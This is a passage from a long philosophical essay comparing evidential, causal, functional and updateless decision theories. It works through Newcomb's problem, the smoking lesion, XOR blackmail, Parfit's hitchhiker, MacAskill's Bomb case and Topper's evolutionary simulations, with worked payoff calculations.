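These are the expected values EDT gives in Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing, so EDT seems to forbid smoking. Even a weak correlation is enough. With the same payoffs, refraining has the higher expected value whenever someone who smokes is more than about 0.1 percentage points more likely to have the lesion than someone who refrains.

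Almost everyone thinks the evidential advice to refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem is wrong. Refraining can't change whether the agent has the lesion, and it costs her $1,000. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat this problem and Newcomb's problem alike, so she should either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain.

The advance commitments from the chewing-gum case suggest that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion aren't so similar. A CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast, but she wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, because that would cost her $1,000 and leave her chance of cancer unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite a 2004 paper by Burgess for this point, say the difference is that the predictor reasons about what she will do and the lesion doesn't. FDT's graphs include an arrow for the predictor but none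 for the lesion.

An evidential theorist can distinguish the smoking lesion case from Newcomb's problem without adopting those graphs. If someone else had bound the agent not to smoke, her not smoking would be no evidence about the lesion, because the binding would explain it. But her taking one box would still be excellent evidence that the closed box was full, even if someone had bound her to do so before the forecast. So whether refraining from smoking is good news depends on why she refrains, and EDT's defenders look to this dependence for a way to permit smoking.

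### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own mind learns nothing about the lesion from deciding to smoke. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle", that she feels before deciding.

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to.
2. The agent can tell whether she wants to smoke.
3. Once she has taken that desire into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion.
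4. So her chance of cancer is the same whether she smokes or not, and EDT recommends smoking.

Suppose she feels a craving and concludes that she is 90% likely to have the lesion. Her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%, but she already has this bad news before she decides whether to smoke. Smoking is now worth 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000, and refraining is worth $108,000.

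In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz questions the first two steps. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the condition also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers, and Schwarz agrees, that the agent is then really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no sign of the condition.

He is more worried about the second step. EDT requires an agent's choices to fit her beliefs and desires, but it doesn't require her to know what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would find out by deliberating, because as she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will. Schwarz replies that smoking would still be bad news while she is only fairly confident, and that by the time she is certain, she has already decided.

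Schwarz offers a version of the case that avoids the tickle defence. A gene causes cancer and also a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know this. All carriers smoke, so if she refrains she can be confident that she isn't one, and under EDT she should refrain. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. It requires her to be so ignorant of her own desires that she can't tell a mild liking for cigarettes from a craving that outweighs her fear of death. Yudkowsky and Soares think the original case has a similar fault and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

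### The same defence at the boxes

The tickle defence could also undermine the evidential case for one-boxing, and Eells himself used it to argue for taking both boxes. If the forecast is based on beliefs and desires that the agent already knows she has, taking one box gives her no further evidence that the closed box is full.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, reached it differently, by requiring acts to be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes she has finally decided on it. To apply the test, she has to imagine deciding on one act but performing another, for example because her hand slips.

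| She supposes she has decided on | Chance the closed box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, taking both looks better, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable, but two-boxing is. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of requiring acts to be ratifiable because this sometimes rules out every act. In the Death in Damascus case, for example, no act is ratifiable.

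In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed uses the tickle defence only when the bad condition influences the agent's choice entirely through her present beliefs and desires, and when she knows enough about both. He thinks realistic medical cases meet these conditions. But two players in a prisoner's dilemma may also resemble each other in how they reason or how they carry out their decisions, and neither can detect this kind of similarity just by noticing what she wants. According to Schwarz, these dilemmas are the only realistic versions of Newcomb's problem that Ahmed recognizes.

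The same answer applies to a predictor. Two people who want the money equally and believe the same things about the boxes may still reason their way to different choices, and a good predictor would forecast a different choice for each. So an agent can know her own desires without knowing what the predictor forecast. She gets further evidence about the forecast when she learns which choice her reasoning leads to. But if she already knows that she follows EDT and can work out what it recommends, she may also know that choice in advance.

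### Certainty about one's own act

Because evidential decision theory (EDT) can't evaluate an act with a probability of zero, an agent who is certain what she will do can end up doing anything, as Spohn noted in 1977. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. If an EDT agent is certain that she will take the $1, she can't calculate the value of taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Her belief about what type of agent she was turns out to be correct only because she held it.

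They also suggest that the tickle defence and ratification can be seen as ways of choosing the agent's initial beliefs so that one-boxing has zero probability. On this reading, the agent two-boxes because she has no other act left to consider under EDT.

EDT's defenders say that nobody should be so certain, because a cosmic ray might strike the agent's brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add the ray to the problem. With a tiny probability, it makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

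Suppose an evidential agent is almost certain that she will decide on the $1. If she then takes the $100, a cosmic ray is almost certainly responsible. Taking the $100 therefore looks like a loss of $900, so she takes the $1. She is right that she needs the check-up on the rare occasions when she takes the $100, because only a cosmic ray ever makes her take it. CDT and FDT agents ignore this correlation and take the $100.

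A little doubt about what she will decide can lead her to take the $100, but doubt only about whether an accident will interfere cannot. Say the chance of a ray is one in a million. Taking the $100 looks worse than taking the $1 only if it makes a ray more than about 9.9% likely, which happens only if she thinks the chance of her deciding on the $100 is below about nine in a million. If she thinks that chance is one in ten thousand, taking the $100 makes a ray only about 1% likely, so she takes it.

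An evidential theorist can say that a sensible agent would never start out so sure of choosing the $1. This seems true, but EDT doesn't explain why. The agent's belief is accurate, and following the theory gives her no reason to revise it.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which self-knowledge doesn't rescue EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "one or the other but not both".)

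| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Paying type | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 |
| Refusing type | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Before any letter arrives, the expected losses are:

Paying type: $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p)

Refusing type: $1,000,000p

If p is 1%, people of the paying type lose $10,990 on average and people of the refusing type lose $10,000. Their houses are equally likely to have termites.

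Once an EDT agent has the letter, though, paying means that she certainly has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing means that she certainly has them and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls this correlation spurious, because Levinstein and Soares think that paying is a sign that the house has no termites but does nothing to prevent them.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither the tickle defence nor ratification would stop her from paying. They are right about the tickle defence, because even if she knows her desires perfectly, she can still infer from her act whether she has termites. Ratification is less clear. If the predictor forecasts her decision and she might fail to carry it out, then supposing that she has decided to pay makes her sure that the house is sound. She would then rather keep the $1,000, so only refusing is ratifiable. But their predictor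 foresees the act itself, so he would have allowed for any such failure.

An evidential theorist can reply that the agent is deciding after the letter has arrived, not choosing a type in advance. Among people who have the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. If the one-boxers' winnings are a reason to take one box, the payers' smaller losses should be a reason to pay. EDT also recommends that, if she gets the chance before a letter can arrive, she bind herself to refuse.

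This reply is consistent, but the comparison is less fair than the one in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers do better among all players. Payers do worse when everyone is counted. They do better only among people who get a letter, because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound.

### Managing the news

Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He compared its followers to ostriches. Ahmed answers that a theory would deserve this comparison if it told people to change their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that made them think everything was fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because the news that someone had taken it wouldn't be good news about anything else.

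Isaacs and Levinstein accept this point about the pill but think Lewis was right about EDT. In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. John then goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. The light is red with 90% probability and green with 10% after tails, and the reverse after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John knows that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen it.

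If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he may be in the second round, seeing a red light that he himself arranged in the first. Suppose the lights also differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when one might have the same experience twice. His confidence that he will be tortured if he pays is then about 86.7%. EDT therefore recommends paying, provided that he cares enough about avoiding torture compared with keeping a dollar.

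Paying doesn't change how the coin landed, and the kidnappers torture payers as often as non-payers. It only makes red lights more common, so each one is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that EDT's defenders can't appeal to results here, because the payers are poorer and no safer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, also describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He thinks the one-boxers' higher winnings don't show much, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

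## Judging an act by the policy behind it

CDT and EDT both sometimes recommend that an agent bind herself to an act that the same theory would later recommend against. A CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should bind herself to take one box, and an EDT agent who expects XOR blackmail should bind herself not to pay. Some philosophers remove this mismatch by holding that an act is rational if it belongs to the best disposition or policy the agent could have, even if another act would leave her better off in her current situation. They still agree that an agent's act and her type can differ.

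### From the best type to the right act

David Gauthier gave a well-known version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves her interests best each time she chooses. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess a person's type more accurately than chance.

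Suppose two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. Half the population are constrained maximizers. Write p for the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and e for the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit one of them. All other meetings end in mutual defection, so the average payoffs are:

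Constrained maximizer: 4 + ½ × p × 3 − ½ × e × 3

Straightforward maximizer: 4 + ½ × e × 6

Constrained maximizers do better if p is more than three times e. But a constrained maximizer who meets someone about to cooperate would still get 10 by defecting and only 7 by cooperating. Gauthier dealt with this by adding the principle that if a disposition is rational to have, the choices that express it are rational too.

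He later changed the test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), asking whether an agent who carries out her plan can still expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise usually passes, because she gained something by making it. Carrying out a threat that deterred no one doesn't pass, because she would have been better off not making it.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is about people who make a series of choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and considers only plans that she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it, even if she would have chosen differently later without a plan. McClennen argues on practical grounds for being resolute, because resolute people get more of what they want and don't have to spend resources on restricting their later choices.

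Bermúdez (2010) argues in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that if a theory of rationality makes room for resoluteness, its role in assessing what people do conflicts with its role in guiding them while they do it. An agent halfway through a plan can agree that the whole plan was the best available and still want a reason to take the next step.

Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory doesn't require the agent to have a plan. Schwarz describes a family of theories, including Fisher's, in which an agent deliberately chooses the act that successful agents in her situation are disposed to choose. She need not have heard of the situation before, which matters because agents who face Newcomb's problem usually haven't heard of it.

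Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) described agents who can't bind themselves and whom standard decision theory leads into disaster, one choice at a time. They argued that a decision rule isn't at fault if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer this way. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates, and suggests rejecting it. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) miss the million only because they didn't bind themselves before the forecast, so the defence would excuse CDT as well. Meacham also considers cohesive expected utility theory, a rule that makes binding unnecessary by telling an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act. The rule has a causal and an evidential version.

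Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on Less Wrong in 2009, reaches similar verdicts without imagining that anyone binds herself. It is the theory that one should act on the policy that is best by one's prior, before any observation is taken into account. If π is a policy, x is what the agent observes and V is the utility of the outcome, the UDT agent proceeds differently from one who updates on x:

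UDT: find the policy π that maximizes E(V | π), then do π(x)

Updating: having seen x, find the action a that maximizes E(V | x, a)

A UDT agent can act on what she learns, because her policy can make her choice depend on it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill raises the worry that she would ignore it. Suppose his prior was that he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He thinks the prior favours avocado, though he should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so someone who follows it eats hummus.

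UDT and updating give the same answer about sandwiches because nothing else depends on what MacAskill would do if he found that he likes hummus. They can differ if what an agent would do on seeing x affects something other than what happens after she sees it, such as her chance of seeing x. Demski compares UDT to choosing the best strategy for a one-player game as a whole. Game theorists often also require each later part of a strategy to be best from that point on, but UDT drops this requirement.

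### Parfit's objection and the toxin

Derek Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily very irrational, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is irrational, even though behaving that way protects his children. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally.

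The blogger omnizoid raises the same objection to FDT in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. The post imagines someone who is very likely to create people if they will cut off their own legs for no benefit once they exist. It may be good to be the leg-cutting type, since that type is more likely to exist. But omnizoid thinks a person who already exists would be irrational to cut off her legs, and that FDT describes what type of agent to be rather than what it is wise to do. One reader replied that people should stop using the word "rational" and ask what they are trying to accomplish. If FDT makes him better off and CDT only lets him call himself rational, he prefers FDT. That is a fair answer from someone who is still choosing a type, but it gives the person who already exists no reason to cut off her legs.

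Kavka's toxin puzzle shows the same gap between having a reason to intend an act and having a reason to do it, but without a predictor. An agent is offered money for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. When the afternoon comes, the agent has nothing left to gain by drinking. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and that they also need a reason to do the intended act.

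The plan to drink passes Gauthier's later test even at noon, because an agent who carries it out ends up with $10,000 and a few bad hours, which is better than having had no plan and no money. A resolute chooser drinks too. Someone who follows Parfit can agree that it would be worth taking a pill that made her drink, and still say that drinking is pointless. All of them agree about which plan has the better outcome, but they disagree about whether an agent who has already benefited from being the type who drinks has a reason to drink.

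### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Parfit also supplied the case that many defenders of policies find most persuasive. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000.

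| | Driver judges her correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges her (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Rescued, pays $1,000 | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| She would not pay | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, pays nothing | $990,000 |

Once she is in the city, neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to pay. She is already safe, and learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver probably leaves her there. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, assumes the driver is only 70% accurate, and people who would pay still lose an average of $300,700, compared with $700,000 for people who wouldn't.

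The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, has the same structure. The agent sees into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if he predicts that she would leave the $1,000 in the first box when she sees that both are full. The million corresponds to the rescue, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver.

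An agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. FDT and UDT compare what the agent would win under different policies for what to do if she sees a full box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if she sees an *empty* one.

If her answer is to take one box, the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and she gets the million. In the remaining 1% she finds the box empty and gets $1,000 if she takes both:

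0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If her answer is to take both, the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time and she gets $1,001,000. The other 99% of the time she finds the box empty:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010.) An agent should obviously take the $1,000 when the other box is empty, so q is 1, and the expected payoff is $990,010 for taking one box on seeing the million and $11,000 for taking both. Whatever q is, taking one box on seeing the million is worth at least $979,010 more.

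The first figure is $10 higher than the $990,000 that FDT agents expect when the closed box is opaque, because an agent who sees that the predictor has wrongly left the box empty can still take the $1,000. FDT agents therefore do slightly better with transparent boxes, while an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in FDT's favour, because economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something.

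The calculation is odd, though, because an agent who can see the million has to evaluate taking both boxes by imagining that she probably sees an empty box. The $11,000 is an average in which she finds the box empty 99% of the time, although she can already see that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they feel somewhat tempted to take both boxes, but they point out that 99 out of 100 people who would give in never see the million.

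They also ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, when the two problems are equivalent. Perhaps people respond to what is most vivid, which is the visible money in one case and death in the desert in the other, or perhaps paying the driver seems like a moral duty. They conclude that these intuitions deserve little trust. But if people think they should pay because they owe the driver something, they are responding to a reason that has no counterpart in the box problem, not just to the wording. A fairer comparison would replace the driver with a machine that nobody owes anything, and it is less obvious that people would want to pay the machine.

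### Acting as if already bound

Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were reasoning as evidential decision theorists. Most thought committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Many agreed, after some discussion, that the same reasoning would support taking one box when both boxes are transparent.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this idea to argue against CDT and EDT. Given advance notice of the transparent version, followers of both theories would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and often uses resources. An agent who would act the same way without binding herself saves those resources and can handle problems she didn't foresee.

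Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory should endorse its own use. If a CDT agent could rewrite her own reasoning, CDT would advise her to stop using it for forecasts not yet made but keep using it for those already made. They say some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational choices can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory correct if it advises people to give it up as soon as they can.

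A CDT agent can accept everything in the argument except the last step. She would bind herself because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. If she merely acts as though she had bound herself, she acts after the forecast, so her act does not cause the box to be filled. It would have been good for her to be predictable in that way, but whether she was is already settled by the time she reaches the boxes. To get from "I should have been bound" to "I should act as if I were", she needs a further premise, such as FDT's claim that the forecast depends on the output of her decision function, or a principle like Gauthier's.

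Another possibility is that past decisions give people reasons to act. Schwarz thinks that an agent who has bound herself no longer decides anything when the time comes. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, holds instead that she stays in rational control and that her earlier decision seems to have authority over what she does. On his account, the decision does not trigger a mechanism that later forces her to act.

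If Ferrero is right, someone who decided yesterday to take one box might do so today because of that decision, without being an automaton. This doesn't help an agent who made no such decision. She would have to give the same authority to a decision she *would* have made if someone had asked her in time, which is roughly what Meacham's cohesive rule and UDT require. A hypothetical promise usually binds people less than a real one, so giving a hypothetical decision that authority needs a separate argument.

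A July 2026 proposal avoids the problem by conceding Parfit's point. It separates decision theory, which would study which acts are rational, from "commitment theory", which would study which acts it is good to have committed oneself to, rational or not. Since some commitments are beneficial, the proposal recommends immediately making a very general one, which is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver when she reaches the city. She may think paying is irrational, but she pays because she is now the kind of person who does, which is why the driver rescued her.

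In practice she does what FDT recommends, but she doesn't have to claim that her act is rational or that it influences the past. The proposal also doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, since people can disagree about what a commitment would achieve just as they disagree about acts.

The great commitment can't influence a predictor who examined the agent before she made it. According to the proposal, almost nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter, which is probably true outside thought experiments. But the proposal also calls making the commitment tautologically good, which seems hasty, because which commitments are good depends on which predictors a person will meet. An agent would also have to decide which moment to judge from, since a commitment that looks good before she learns something may look terrible afterwards.

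### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a case in which the commitment looks terrible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago forecast her choice by simulating her, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the forecast was Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and wrote in a note that the forecast was Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

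CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left. If her decision function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill finds this worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He thinks it violates a principle that any plausible decision theory should respect:

Under the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each action would bring her should choose the action with the highest utility.

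He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, and says a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

From the point of view of someone who hasn't yet seen the note, Left looks much better. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. If she is the type who would take Left even on seeing a bomb, she burns only when the predictor errs:

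Expected loss from the Left policy: D × 10⁻²⁴

Expected loss from the Right policy: about $100

The Left policy is better unless D is more than about $10²⁶. People accept far greater risks of death to save far less money, for instance when they drive across town to a cheaper shop.

Demski replies to MacAskill along these lines, pointing out that the problem stipulates that people who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb. He compares MacAskill to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and then calls the bet irrational. But unlike the gambler, who has already lost, the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box.

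Another commenter, Vaniver, describes a bet that is a closer match. A predictor offers the agent two dollars to one on a fair coin. If she wins, he pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. If she loses, she is free to back out. Someone who would pay gains 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, and someone who would back out gains nothing. But once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar. As several commenters noticed, it also requires the hitchhiker not to pay the driver. MacAskill accepts such verdicts about acts, so these cases don't show that he contradicts himself. They show that the principle rules out more than burning to death, and that someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can't rely on it.

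Demski also questions how MacAskill sets up the problem. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction". The construction fixes how likely each situation is, and he would judge an agent by how well she does across all of them. By this standard, Bomb is a problem in which almost everyone who would take Left finds an empty box and saves $100. If someone left out the predictor and simply offered a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, the problem would be the same under CDT and EDT, but under FDT it would be a different problem, in which the agent should pay the fee.

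Knowing how a problem was constructed doesn't mean the agent should choose as if she were still at the start of the construction, though it is reasonable to ask where the problem's odds come from. Vaniver says FDT agents should do well from a problem's "natural" starting point, not from just any starting point, but doesn't explain how to find the natural one. If the construction starts after the agent has read the note, the best policy is to take Right.

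The theories that judge acts by policies also give different verdicts in Bomb. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, an agent should give up the plan to take Left when she sees the bomb, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never had a plan. A good predictor would foresee this, so she would nearly always find a bomb and pay $100. She would, however, avoid the horrible death that awaits an agent who keeps the plan in the rare case where that agent finds a bomb. In the July 2026 proposal, an agent who has made the great commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self.

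One commenter suspects that the case is persuasive because people have trouble reasoning about tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and using a higher error rate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, people who would take Left lose $10 on average and people who would take Right lose $99. The Left policy sounds much more sensible in this version. MacAskill's objection still applies, because an agent following this policy who sees the fine in the box must choose to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100.

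### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor showed the simulated agent, and several commenters on his post think this matters. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. Taking an empty box is free, so anyone would do it, and the predictor would have forecast Left. If the real agent nevertheless finds a bomb, the predictor has made a mistake, and the forecast didn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In that case UDT recommends taking Right, as every other theory does.

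Now suppose the simulation saw a bomb. The real agent and the simulated one then have the same experience, so the agent can't tell which of them she is. One commenter thinks that, given the odds in the problem, she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left so that the real person finds no bomb.

Another commenter describes how she might reason if she cared only about herself. If she is a simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. So she should take Right. UDT can't accommodate this reasoning because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and a history contains no fact about which person in it is "me". The commenter thinks this is a problem for a theory of how humans should decide, but not for building an AI, since there seems to be no reason to give an AI such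 selfish values.

In the discussion under *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai makes a similar point about what he calls indexical values. He thinks humans seem to have them and that what to do about this is a big open problem. He isn't satisfied with simply using CDT, because people who could modify themselves would have an incentive to get rid of both CDT and their indexical values.

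A selfish agent would still have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to take Left. When a reader pointed this out, the commenter who had raised the problem answered that the agent could say she never did, and didn't know how to reply to that. The question about the simulation therefore leads back to whether she should act as if she had already bound herself.

The predictor might also have forecast her choice without simulating anyone. The July 2026 version of the case leaves out the simulation and specifies that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. In that version she knows she is the real person, and FDT still recommends Left.

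### Whether any type is best overall

All these theories need a way to say which disposition or policy is best, and the answer may depend on the world. Newcomb's Revenge, the game in which Schwarz's demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the *original* problem, is a simple test. Suppose both predictors are always right. People disposed to one-box in the original problem are $999,000 richer than two-boxers if they meet Newcomb's predictor and $1,000,000 poorer if they meet the demon. If s is the chance that an agent's one encounter is with Newcomb's predictor, the one-boxing disposition is better only if:

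s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,000

This requires s to be above about 50.03%, and Schwarz thinks nobody can say whether it is without knowing more about the world.

He also thinks that the demon is no more unfair than Newcomb's predictor, since each rewards a disposition. By Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition, the two differ because Newcomb's predictor pays for what the agent does in the problem she faces, while the demon pays for what she would do in another one. But this difference only excludes the demon from the problems they use to compare theories. Calling the game unfair doesn't change how much money a person who meets the demon gets.

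UDT handles Newcomb's Revenge better than a fixed disposition to one-box does. A UDT agent chooses a policy for all the situations she might face, weighted by her prior. If she thinks revengeful demons are more common than Newcomb's predictors, she takes both boxes in the original problem too. So the case doesn't show that her policy is wrong, but it does show that judging acts by policies doesn't by itself support one-boxing. One reader of omnizoid's post doubts that there is any "master policy". If someone specified exactly how the environment can read an agent's policy, some policy would be best, but this reader expects it would be extremely hard to find or even approximate.

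Schwarz devised another case, Procreation. A person must decide whether to have children, knowing they would make her miserable. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. Omnizoid objects that she already exists and has nothing to gain. The blogger Heighn replies that the case puts people who follow FDT at a disadvantage, and that the father could just as easily have followed CDT. In that version, FDT agents would live happily without children, and CDT agents wouldn't exist.

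Heighn's reply shows that each theory has cases that favor it, but it doesn't answer the objection that this woman would be making herself miserable for the sake of an existence she already has. As in Bomb, policy theories evaluate her choice from a time when something she now knows was still uncertain, in this case before her birth.

Topper tried to settle the matter with a computer simulation instead of intuition. In the simulation, agents play games, and the more successful ones multiply while the less successful ones die out. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above for Gauthier's constrained maximizers. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of three types. Defectors stand in for CDT agents, cooperators always cooperate, and FDT agents decide after receiving a signal of the other player's type. The signal is right 90% of the time. At the start, FDT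 agents cooperate only if the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent.

Topper's sums for the first generation give these average payoffs:

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors against the other two types because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. They still do better overall because, like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, they cooperate with one another. When two FDT agents interact, both cooperate 81% of the time, while a defector exploits an FDT agent only 5% of the time.

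In each generation the program pairs the agents at random 100 times, copies 1% of them and removes 1%, favouring those with higher scores, and then gives 0.1% a new type at random. FDT agents came to dominate the population, even when CDT agents started with a large majority. In that case they took longer, and succeeded only because the random changes of type kept producing new FDT agents. Without those changes, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. When the signal was 60% accurate or less, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they behaved exactly like defectors. They began to win at around 65% accuracy.

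In Topper's second game, agents face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents took over so quickly that after 200 generations the result was the same even if everyone had started as a CDT agent. He then chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT agents dominated in three of six runs. By his formula, FDT recommends leaving the small reward only if the accuracy is above H / (2H − L), where H is the large reward and L the small one. For example, if L is half of H, the predictor must be right more than two thirds of the time. Below the threshold, FDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do, and neither type has an advantage.

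The third game is less convincing. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come as close as possible to two thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random. When the rest are split equally between CDT and FDT agents, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. The population later settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper programmed the CDT agents to leave other CDT agents out of their predictions, and he concedes that this model of them is rather shallow. CDT doesn't require agents to leave each other out. A causal decision theorist denies that her guess affects the others, but she can still expect people who reason as she does to reach the same number.

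Topper claims that FDT can only ever do better than CDT in the prisoner's dilemma he models. The first two games support a narrower claim, that an agent does better by being a conditional cooperator, or by leaving the $1,000, where others can read her type or intentions well enough and reward her for them. No agent in the prisoner's dilemma can fake the signal of an FDT agent and then defect, and no demon punishes people for being willing to one-box. Adding enough of either would favour other types.

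Topper hoped the simulation would help with the philosophical question of what it means to be rational. But evolution selects types of agent, and Parfit could have predicted which types would win without changing his mind about whether their acts were rational. People who take a drug to resist robbers might also outcompete everyone else.

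## What links a decision to a prediction of it

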